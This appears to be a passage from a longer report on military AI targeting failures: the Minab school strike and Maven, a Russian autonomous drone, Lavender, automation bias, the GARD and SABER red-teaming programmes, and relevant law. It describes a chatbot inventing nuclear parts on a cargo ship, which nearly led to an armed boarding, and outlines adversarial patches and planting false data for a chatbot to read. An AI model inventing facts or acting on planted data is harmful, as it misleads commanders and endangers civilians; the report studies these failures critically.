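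An object can look very different depending on the viewing angle. From 45 degrees above, an upright 10-metre missile looks about as long as a 7-metre object seen side-on. From 10 degrees off the vertical, it looks less than 2 metres long. A person who knows what a missile is can allow for this, but software trained only on side views has no example of the shorter shape.

Simpson blamed the training data, which makes this a clear case of distribution shift. The testers found the failure before any weapon depended on the software. They had changed the sensor, the number of missiles and the angle at once, so the result doesn't show how much the angle contributed.

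Cummings told Defense One that software becomes brittle when its training pictures come mostly from one vantage point. Carmakers can fix this by filming more pedestrians, but the US military can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial pictures generated from real ones, but they can add a missing angle this way only if someone has noticed that it is missing.

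### A drone looking for propane tanks

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and left its software to choose the final target. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank.

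Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. But the case is poor evidence that such drones misidentify civilians, because there is no sign that the software misclassified a person or a house as a propane tank. It may have failed to detect the building, or detected it and planned a bad route, as some driverless cars have done around hazards they had recognised.

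Better software might not have saved anyone, because a drone that worked perfectly would have hit a propane tank at a city petrol station and could have killed more people. The operators put civilians in danger when they chose the destination. Autonomy may also have made it impossible to call off the attack. Ukrainian experts found the same kind of computer in other Russian drones that had no antennas for remote control. If this drone had none either, nobody could have stopped it when people came into view.

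Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The chipmaker Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its Jetson Orin, which costs several hundred dollars and has many civilian uses. This identifies the hardware but does not show what the software did. The stronger evidence is unencrypted data that researchers say they found on a module, including terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

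### A school on an old target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that it had found the United States responsible.

Counts of the dead differ. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) and Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave the same totals as Amnesty and that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed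 at least 178 civilian deaths to American strikes. Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* places 22 of those deaths in another town, Lamerd, which leaves 156 in Minab. The best-supported toll is therefore about 156, including at least 120 children, though several of these counts may rest on the same Iranian records.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances and a painted sports field, and its walls were blue and pink. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target in its records, and officers at Central Command, which ran the war, used those records to create the coordinates for the strike.

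One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. The Pentagon created that database in the 1980s, and staff often still enter information by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

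*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development system carried alerts about records that needed checking again, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites such as the one struck had to wait, and one source told CNN, "It was obviously old info."

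These details come from unnamed people because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The UN mission has published its findings. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military target went beyond negligence and was reckless, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting something civilian. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Pentagon officials describe a building left on an old list, not a strike aimed at a particular man. Both accounts could be true, but if the strike was aimed at a commander, updating the database alone might not have stopped it.

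### How much AI had to do with it

The evidence about AI is weaker than the evidence about old records. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But by September, officials involved in the inquiry were saying that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

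Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted messages and other information into one view of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that in Iran Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to carry out the attack. Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers, though The New York Times reports that Claude did not create targets directly.

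Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the school into Maven with its old military label, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

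None of these officials describes software misreading a picture of the school. If a program ranks targets using a database that lists a school as a naval facility, it can rank the school highly without making any mistake of its own. Adversarial training wouldn't help, because the program receives the wrong label, not an altered image. The failure resembles distribution shift only in that the world had changed since someone collected the data.

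AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, but officials said Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose the software makes no mistakes, but 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong. If an analyst with time to study a recent picture catches nine of those errors, one wrong target remains on the list. If the analyst has no time to look, all ten remain.

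The same kind of error has happened without modern AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and an American air strike on it killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were spread too thin. Staffing was also a problem before Minab. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school. Officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts.

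The September account probably deserves more weight than the one in March, since the inquiry had gone much further by then. But officials may prefer to blame a tool rather than the commanders who set aside alerts, and Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data. According to nearly every account, the records were old. It is not known whether the same officers would have caught the mistake without Maven.

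### Would software have noticed the school?

Some targeting experts hope that more automation will prevent such errors. One proposal is to check each target automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Palantir has added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule it out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some anomalies.

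These checks look for conflicts between records, which is fairly simple for software. Judging from a picture whether a building is a school is harder, and current general-purpose models can get it badly wrong. In November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published tests of models from eight companies on invented targeting cases. Models marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Many also picked the Minab school as a target from satellite pictures taken as recently as 2025, years after its sports field and painted walls appeared.

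Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. This suggests that a recent picture would not have been enough to save the school if a model like this had been the only check. The military base next door may have caused the error, since a model can use a building's surroundings as a clue.

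If the trials were independent, a result of 22 out of 32 means the model would pick this school between about half and four fifths of the time. It does not measure the error rate for other schools, because all 32 trials concerned the same site. In another experiment, Vals asked the models to select military targets in artificial drone pictures, which may differ from real footage. Asking a model to find targets may also make it more likely to mark something even when everyone in the picture is a civilian.

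Anthropic replied that the test measured Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation, and that its rules clearly forbid such uses. OpenAI's models were among the best but also made mistakes. As Știrile ProTV points out, the test does not show who or what chose the school in February. But its results are evidence against using a general-purpose model as the safeguard that catches old records.

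### Nuclear parts that did not exist

Maven appears to have repeated an old mistake at Minab, but in another case a chatbot made a new one. According to Business Today's summary of a CNN report, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The ship had no such parts on board, but the analyst didn't check the claim and used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence briefing.

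Senior commanders trusted the briefing and authorised an interception. Warplanes were in the air and armed Americans were preparing to board the ship when a last-minute intervention stopped them. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

AI developers call this kind of invention a hallucination. A language model produces text that is likely to follow from its input, and it can fill a gap with a plausible detail that appears in none of its sources. The error did not require anyone to alter the manifest. It also differs from the error in the Air Force test, where the software confused real objects seen from an unfamiliar angle.

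Using AI a second time made the briefing look better but added no evidence. Police made a similar mistake when they followed a face recognition match with a photo line-up, because both steps relied on the same resemblance. To test the chatbot's claim, someone had to check the manifest and the intercepted signals for the nuclear parts.

The judgement about war comes from one unnamed source, and boarding a merchant ship would not necessarily have led to war. But commanders don't usually send armed troops to a ship because of a rumour, so the incident shows how far an invented detail can get once it looks like ordinary intelligence. A former senior official told CNN that the military's internal tools are often "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

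### Civilians who resemble fighters on paper

Some targeting software looks for people rather than buildings or missiles. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli soldiers and intelligence officials, reported that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. According to The National's *Israel, Gaza and AI machines* (2024), an opinion article about the investigation, developers trained Lavender on the characteristics of known militants. It gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on details such as their age, sex, movements, phone use, contacts and WhatsApp groups. Senior officers decided how high a score made someone a target.

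A program that identifies suspected fighters can be right about most people and still flag many civilians, because civilians greatly outnumber fighters. If a place has 97,000 civilians and 3,000 fighters, a program that flags 80% of the fighters and only 1% of the civilians would flag 2,400 fighters and 970 civilians. Civilians would then make up 29% of the people on its list.

Those mistakes affect some civilians more than others. If most known fighters are young men, being a young man raises a person's score. Suppose that 900 of the 970 mistakes fall on the 20,000 civilians who are young men, and the other 70 on the remaining 77,000. A young civilian man's chance of being on the list is then 4.5%, about 50 times that of other civilians. A fighter's brother who shares his contacts, or a neighbour in the same WhatsApp group, could face an even higher risk.

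War can also change the patterns the program learned, a problem known as distribution shift. People who flee bombing move often, stay at unfamiliar addresses and may borrow phones. If the program learned in calmer times to associate such behaviour with militants, it may begin to flag displaced families.

One officer estimated that the human check took about 20 seconds per target and mostly confirmed that the person was male. That would remove women the program had flagged by mistake, but it couldn't identify civilian men, who are the most likely to be listed wrongly.

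Vision software can also treat civilians unequally. If its training pictures show many men carrying rifles but few carrying crutches or farm tools, it may mistake a crutch or a hoe for a weapon. Disabled people and farmers would then be in more danger than others, even if the software did well on average. Some failures of face recognition had a similar cause.

The claims about Lavender remain disputed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, says outsiders can't fully judge them unless Israel's army gives access to its systems. It also says such models will probably reproduce the biases of the people who create, train and test them. The 20-second checks and the army's alleged acceptance of the lists without examining the raw intelligence would be human decisions, so a less biased program would not correct them.

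### Looking for an attack

Nobody has publicly traced a strike on civilians to an adversarial example. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that enemies will increasingly corrupt the data that military AI relies on, and that an attempt to fool a targeting system could harm civilians, but it gives no example of a strike caused this way. It does mention the Chinese ship, and an enemy could in principle get the same result deliberately by planting a false manifest where a chatbot would read it.

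The evidence that the Minab strike involved no adversarial attack is fairly convincing. The known errors were in a database, which a computed pattern on the school's roof would not have affected. A government accused of a war crime would also have a strong reason to say that the enemy had tricked it, but President Trump at first blamed Iran for firing the missile, not for fooling American software.

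Elsewhere, the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence. Investigators would need the original sensor data and the exact version of the software to rerun it without a suspicious pattern, as they could after a car crash. An explosion may destroy the marked object, leaving the army's recording as the only record of the pattern. The army has good reason to keep that recording secret, since it could show other enemies which patterns work. The attacker also has a reason to stay silent if the trick might work again.

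Too few incidents are known to show how common attacks are, and the known ones are not a random sample, because journalists can report only the failures they learn about.

Even the inquiry into the widely known Minab strike remains secret. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials had said it was nearly complete months earlier, but the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so the 30 days might not begin for some time.

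## Whether human review, testing and law contain the failures

Armies, hospitals and police forces usually have a person check a machine-learning system's output before anyone acts on it, because the person may have information the system lacks. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. The system did not use machine learning, but human review is meant to catch this kind of error. Experiments suggest that most people are less willing than Petrov was to doubt a machine.

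### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a usually reliable computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them to act. When the computer failed to flag a problem, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When it prompted an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, they took that action 65% of the time.

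Experts do this too. Dratsch and others (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread most of the wrongly labelled pictures. The Swedish trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI, is consistent with this, because good advice on most pictures can outweigh bad advice on a few. But an attacker can choose which pictures come with bad advice.

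In a task closer to targeting, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. This supports teaching soldiers how their software fails, though a survey task with nothing at stake is weak evidence of how operators behave under fire.

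Better software can also make the reviewer's job harder, because its errors are rarer and rare things can be easier to miss. Wolfe and others (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged in that campaign, nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

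Patriot was automated, but it recognised missiles using rules that engineers had written, not rules learned from data. British investigators found that the rule the Tornado triggered was much too broad because it covered many types of missile from around the world. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly also appeared not to be working.

The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The investigators found that the crew's training had focused on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

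The deaths therefore show that a trained person in the decision chain may fail to stop a machine's mistake. They don't show how often this happens, since nobody counted the times when Patriot crews correctly held fire. More time would have helped the first crew, but an air-defence crew facing a real missile doesn't have that time.

### Mistakes that never reach the reviewer

A reviewer can catch false positives, because the software puts them on the screen, but may never see false negatives. Suppose software searches 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show a missile launcher, and flags 80 of the launchers and 400 harmless objects. A perfect reviewer who sees only what it flags will reject the 400 false alarms but miss the other 20 launchers.

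The reviewer could also check a random sample of the pictures that the software didn't flag. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missed launchers, they would have to look at about 1,300 of those 9,520 pictures, which would nearly quadruple their work. Finding one would at least show that the software had a gap, and testers could then look for others like it.

Human review is therefore a better safeguard against striking a bus than against overlooking a tank. This matters to the dispute because those who want human control mostly fear the first mistake, while RAND studied the second. Even to catch a false positive, the reviewer needs evidence from a separate source. The reviewer may lack it if attackers corrupt what the operator sees, as Amoroso and colleagues warn they can, or if the reviewer uses a chatbot to check a chatbot, as the analyst did.

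American doctrine is moving towards less review. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance that describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Someone who must approve each strike can prevent one by doing nothing, but someone who only monitors has to notice the mistake and intervene in time. The students failed to notice mistakes 41% of the time. The Pentagon told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

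Designers can reduce automation bias. Buçinca and others (2021) found that people relied less on bad advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them commit to an answer before seeing its own. The most effective designs were the least popular, so an army pressed for time might well switch them off.

Airports test their screeners with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices. An army could test its reviewers the same way by putting known mistakes into its exercises, including altered pictures and schools still labelled as military sites. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct targets, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake. Until someone publishes such figures, it will be hard to tell how many errors get past human reviewers.

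### Why a test set is not enough

Testing could find failures before a reviewer has to. If a classifier correctly labels 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, its error rate on pictures from the same source is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only if later pictures are also chosen at random. An enemy chooses pictures to fool the classifier, and can reuse any that work.

A bigger test set doesn't solve the problem of adversarial inputs, because there are too many to try. A patch of 100 squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. A computer testing a million of them every second would need some 40 million billion years to finish. An attacker doesn't have to try them all, because he can use the model's gradient, or its answers to queries, to find which changes help. Testers therefore need a red team, a group that plays the enemy and searches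 for failures. Any failure it finds reveals a weakness, but if it finds none, the system may be sound or the red team may not be good enough, as happened with many defences for image classifiers.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA, whose robot the Marines fooled, has run two programmes on the problem. The first, described in DARPA's *GARD*, was called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. It aimed to replace defences that worked only against particular attacks with ones that worked against broad categories of attack.

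In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, announced that the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, he said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for the programme in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

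The public results are mostly tools for testing. They include Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which developers can use to attack and defend their own models; APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches in real scenes; and a set of deliberately typical defences from Google for researchers to practise on. These tools are useful because poor testing misled researchers for years. But the public results don't include a general defence, and two years later the best image classifiers could still be fooled about a quarter of the time.

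The second programme, SABER, sends a red team against self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years, rather than building defences. DARPA's *SABER* explains that the attacks known from research "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA acknowledged this even though it had just finished a programme of defences. The statement supports the view that nobody has shown such attacks to be practical in war, but not the stronger view that they are impractical.

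DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out SABER, a 24-month programme. After four months of planning, the red team spends nine months attacking ground vehicles and then repeats the exercises with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs SABER, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also tamper with the surroundings, sensors, training data or communication links.

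DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out the rules, which address several of the objections to laboratory work. Each exercise lasts at least a week. The red team's knowledge of the target varies from full to none, and it has to contend with several sensors, such as a drone's colour and thermal cameras. It also has to deliver its attack, by hacking a sensor or putting a patch in the scene. DARPA will measure how far the attack degrades both the machine's performance and its human supervisor's decisions, so SABER could produce the first good evidence on whether human supervision works under a deliberate attack.

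SABER does not cover large language models, which now help military staff assess intelligence. Improving the defences is also outside its scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders.

No results are public. DARPA gave the defence company BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and the contract-listing site BidPulsar shows a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin in the same month. If the 24 months began then, the drone exercises won't finish until about the end of 2027. Even then, the public may not learn the results, because the exercises are secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. An army has good reason not to reveal which patterns fool its drones, but it could publish how many systems the red team fooled,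 and how often.

### Who does the testing

The Pentagon has fewer people to support the responsible use of AI than it planned. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees that use. The department had 378 AI projects in February 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division that supports responsible use had filled three of its 10 posts by then and was unlikely to fill the rest, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April. A council set up to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

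GAO also surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the projects, some of which identify targets. Six had found risks in using their system in the field, which good testing should reveal. But three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, and four said their system's requirements didn't follow the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and on the council but had not carried them out by 22 October.

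Hegseth defended the priority on speed in January, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The argument has some force if a rival's weapons are improving quickly. It is a weaker reason to test less, because a weapon that an enemy can fool may give no advantage even if it arrives early.

The independent office that oversees weapons tests has also shrunk. Hegseth cut nearly 100 of its civilian posts in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee that year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in unfamiliar fields. It also found that staff thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The reorganisation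 did streamline some procedures.

Testers could check whether their tests predict real performance by recording an expected failure rate for each condition before a weapon enters service, then comparing it with the actual rate in service. If a detector was expected to miss 5% of vehicles in fog and it misses 30%, the test was bad even if nobody died. This comparison requires someone to monitor the system in use.

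### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, January 2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. If its software changes, including through machine learning, testers must examine it again. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exemptions for some, such as human-supervised weapons that defend a base against incoming missiles.

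On paper, this covers much of what critics ask for. In 2012, a year before the paper that made adversarial examples famous, the original version already listed "jamming, spoofing, decoys" among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

The directive sets no maximum error rate, however, and doesn't define how much judgement is "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, who in 2023 ran the Pentagon office responsible for it and later published the aircraft experiment, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

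There is also little public evidence of how the senior review works. In March 2019, more than six years after the rule took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the exemptions covered every weapon proposed. The number of reviews since then, and the number of weapons that officials refused or sent back, would show whether the review restrains anyone.

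The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it permits such weapons if they pass its reviews. A Pentagon official recently described the directive as stricter than this, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The definition may also miss much of the relevant software. Bondar and her colleague Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that officials apply it to drones and missiles but not to the programs that combine sensor data and assign targets. They want it to cover any software that can select and attack targets without a person. That broader definition would still leave out programs that only recommend targets for people to approve, as Maven did before the Minab strike. Automation bias is most relevant to programs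 of this kind.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, but they could either strengthen or weaken the testing rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier Pentagon order on AI contracts implied that officials would reassess existing restraints. Congress has separately told the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

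### The laws of war

The laws of war underlie such national rules. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out the two principles that matter most here. Distinction requires an army to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. If they doubt whether a school or a house is in military use, they must presume that it isn't. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

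These duties fall on people, and what is feasible depends on what they know and can do at the time. A commander may know, for example, that a detector does badly on missiles seen from directly above. The detector's 90% confidence is then poor verification at that angle, and if a second drone could look from the side, the commander has a strong legal reason to send it. When a commander knows that a system can be fooled, relying on it alone is therefore harder to defend. Ignorance is not a complete excuse, because the treaty also requires states to review whether they can use a new weapon lawfully.

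The law sets no permitted error rate, so it can't settle by itself whether a detector that is wrong 2% of the time is good enough. Lawyers judge each attack by what a reasonable commander would have done. This standard works badly if the commander never saw the test results, or if nobody ran the tests. A prosecutor usually has to prove intent or something close to it, which is difficult when several people relied on the same software.

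Deceiving an enemy's software is often legal. Armies may use camouflage and decoys, so they may paint a tank with a pattern that hides it from a detector. But they may not kill by pretending to have protected status. Turek's example of an attack was a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. Whether the sticker breaks that rule is debatable, because the rule is about winning an enemy's trust, and a person looking at the tank would still see a tank.

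An enemy who instead marked a real bus to look like a tank would be illegally endangering civilians. The army that fires would still have to take precautions to protect the passengers, because one side's crime doesn't release the other from its duties. If the army knows that such a pattern can fool its system, it has reason to check the target by some means the pattern can't affect.

### The UN talks

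Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement and report to a conference in 2026. The talks resumed in the first week of March, days after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's restrictions. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged the delegates to strengthen safeguards quickly.

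No treaty on lethal autonomous weapons is in force. Countries have not agreed on a definition of them either (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the Geneva group that discusses these weapons works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with landmines, but those with the most advanced weapons might not join.

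A treaty might also overlook deliberate attacks. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, found that proposals for governing military AI rarely address the risk of someone disrupting it. A treaty requiring human control would help against false alarms if the person in control had time and independent evidence, but it would do little about a warning system that an enemy has fooled into reporting nothing.

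### The European rule for civilian systems

Civilian law in Europe is more specific. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and medicine, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their working life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers must take suitable measures against attacks, including adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"), which few other laws mention so directly.

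The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems made only for military use. Cars have their own EU rules, so Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly, though the Commission must take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

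Like the Pentagon's directive, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number, which the standards are supposed to supply. A standard that required only accuracy under small pixel changes would be easy to test against, but meeting it would not show a hospital whether a system works with a new scanner. Many developers will also assess their own compliance, which gives them a reason to choose test attacks that their product withstands.

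Article 14 of the Act also requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias. In general, two people must separately confirm a face recognition match before anyone acts on it, though countries can exempt the police. If each person accepted a false match 65% of the time, as the students did with bad instructions, and they judged independently, both would accept it 42% of the time. If both looked at the same two similar faces, the figure could stay close to 65%. The second check would be much more useful if that person checked where the suspect was at the time, without knowing what the first had decided.

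Developers will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities. If the authorities publish those reports along with the number of systems in use, researchers could see whether products that passed the required tests fail less often than products released before the rules took effect.
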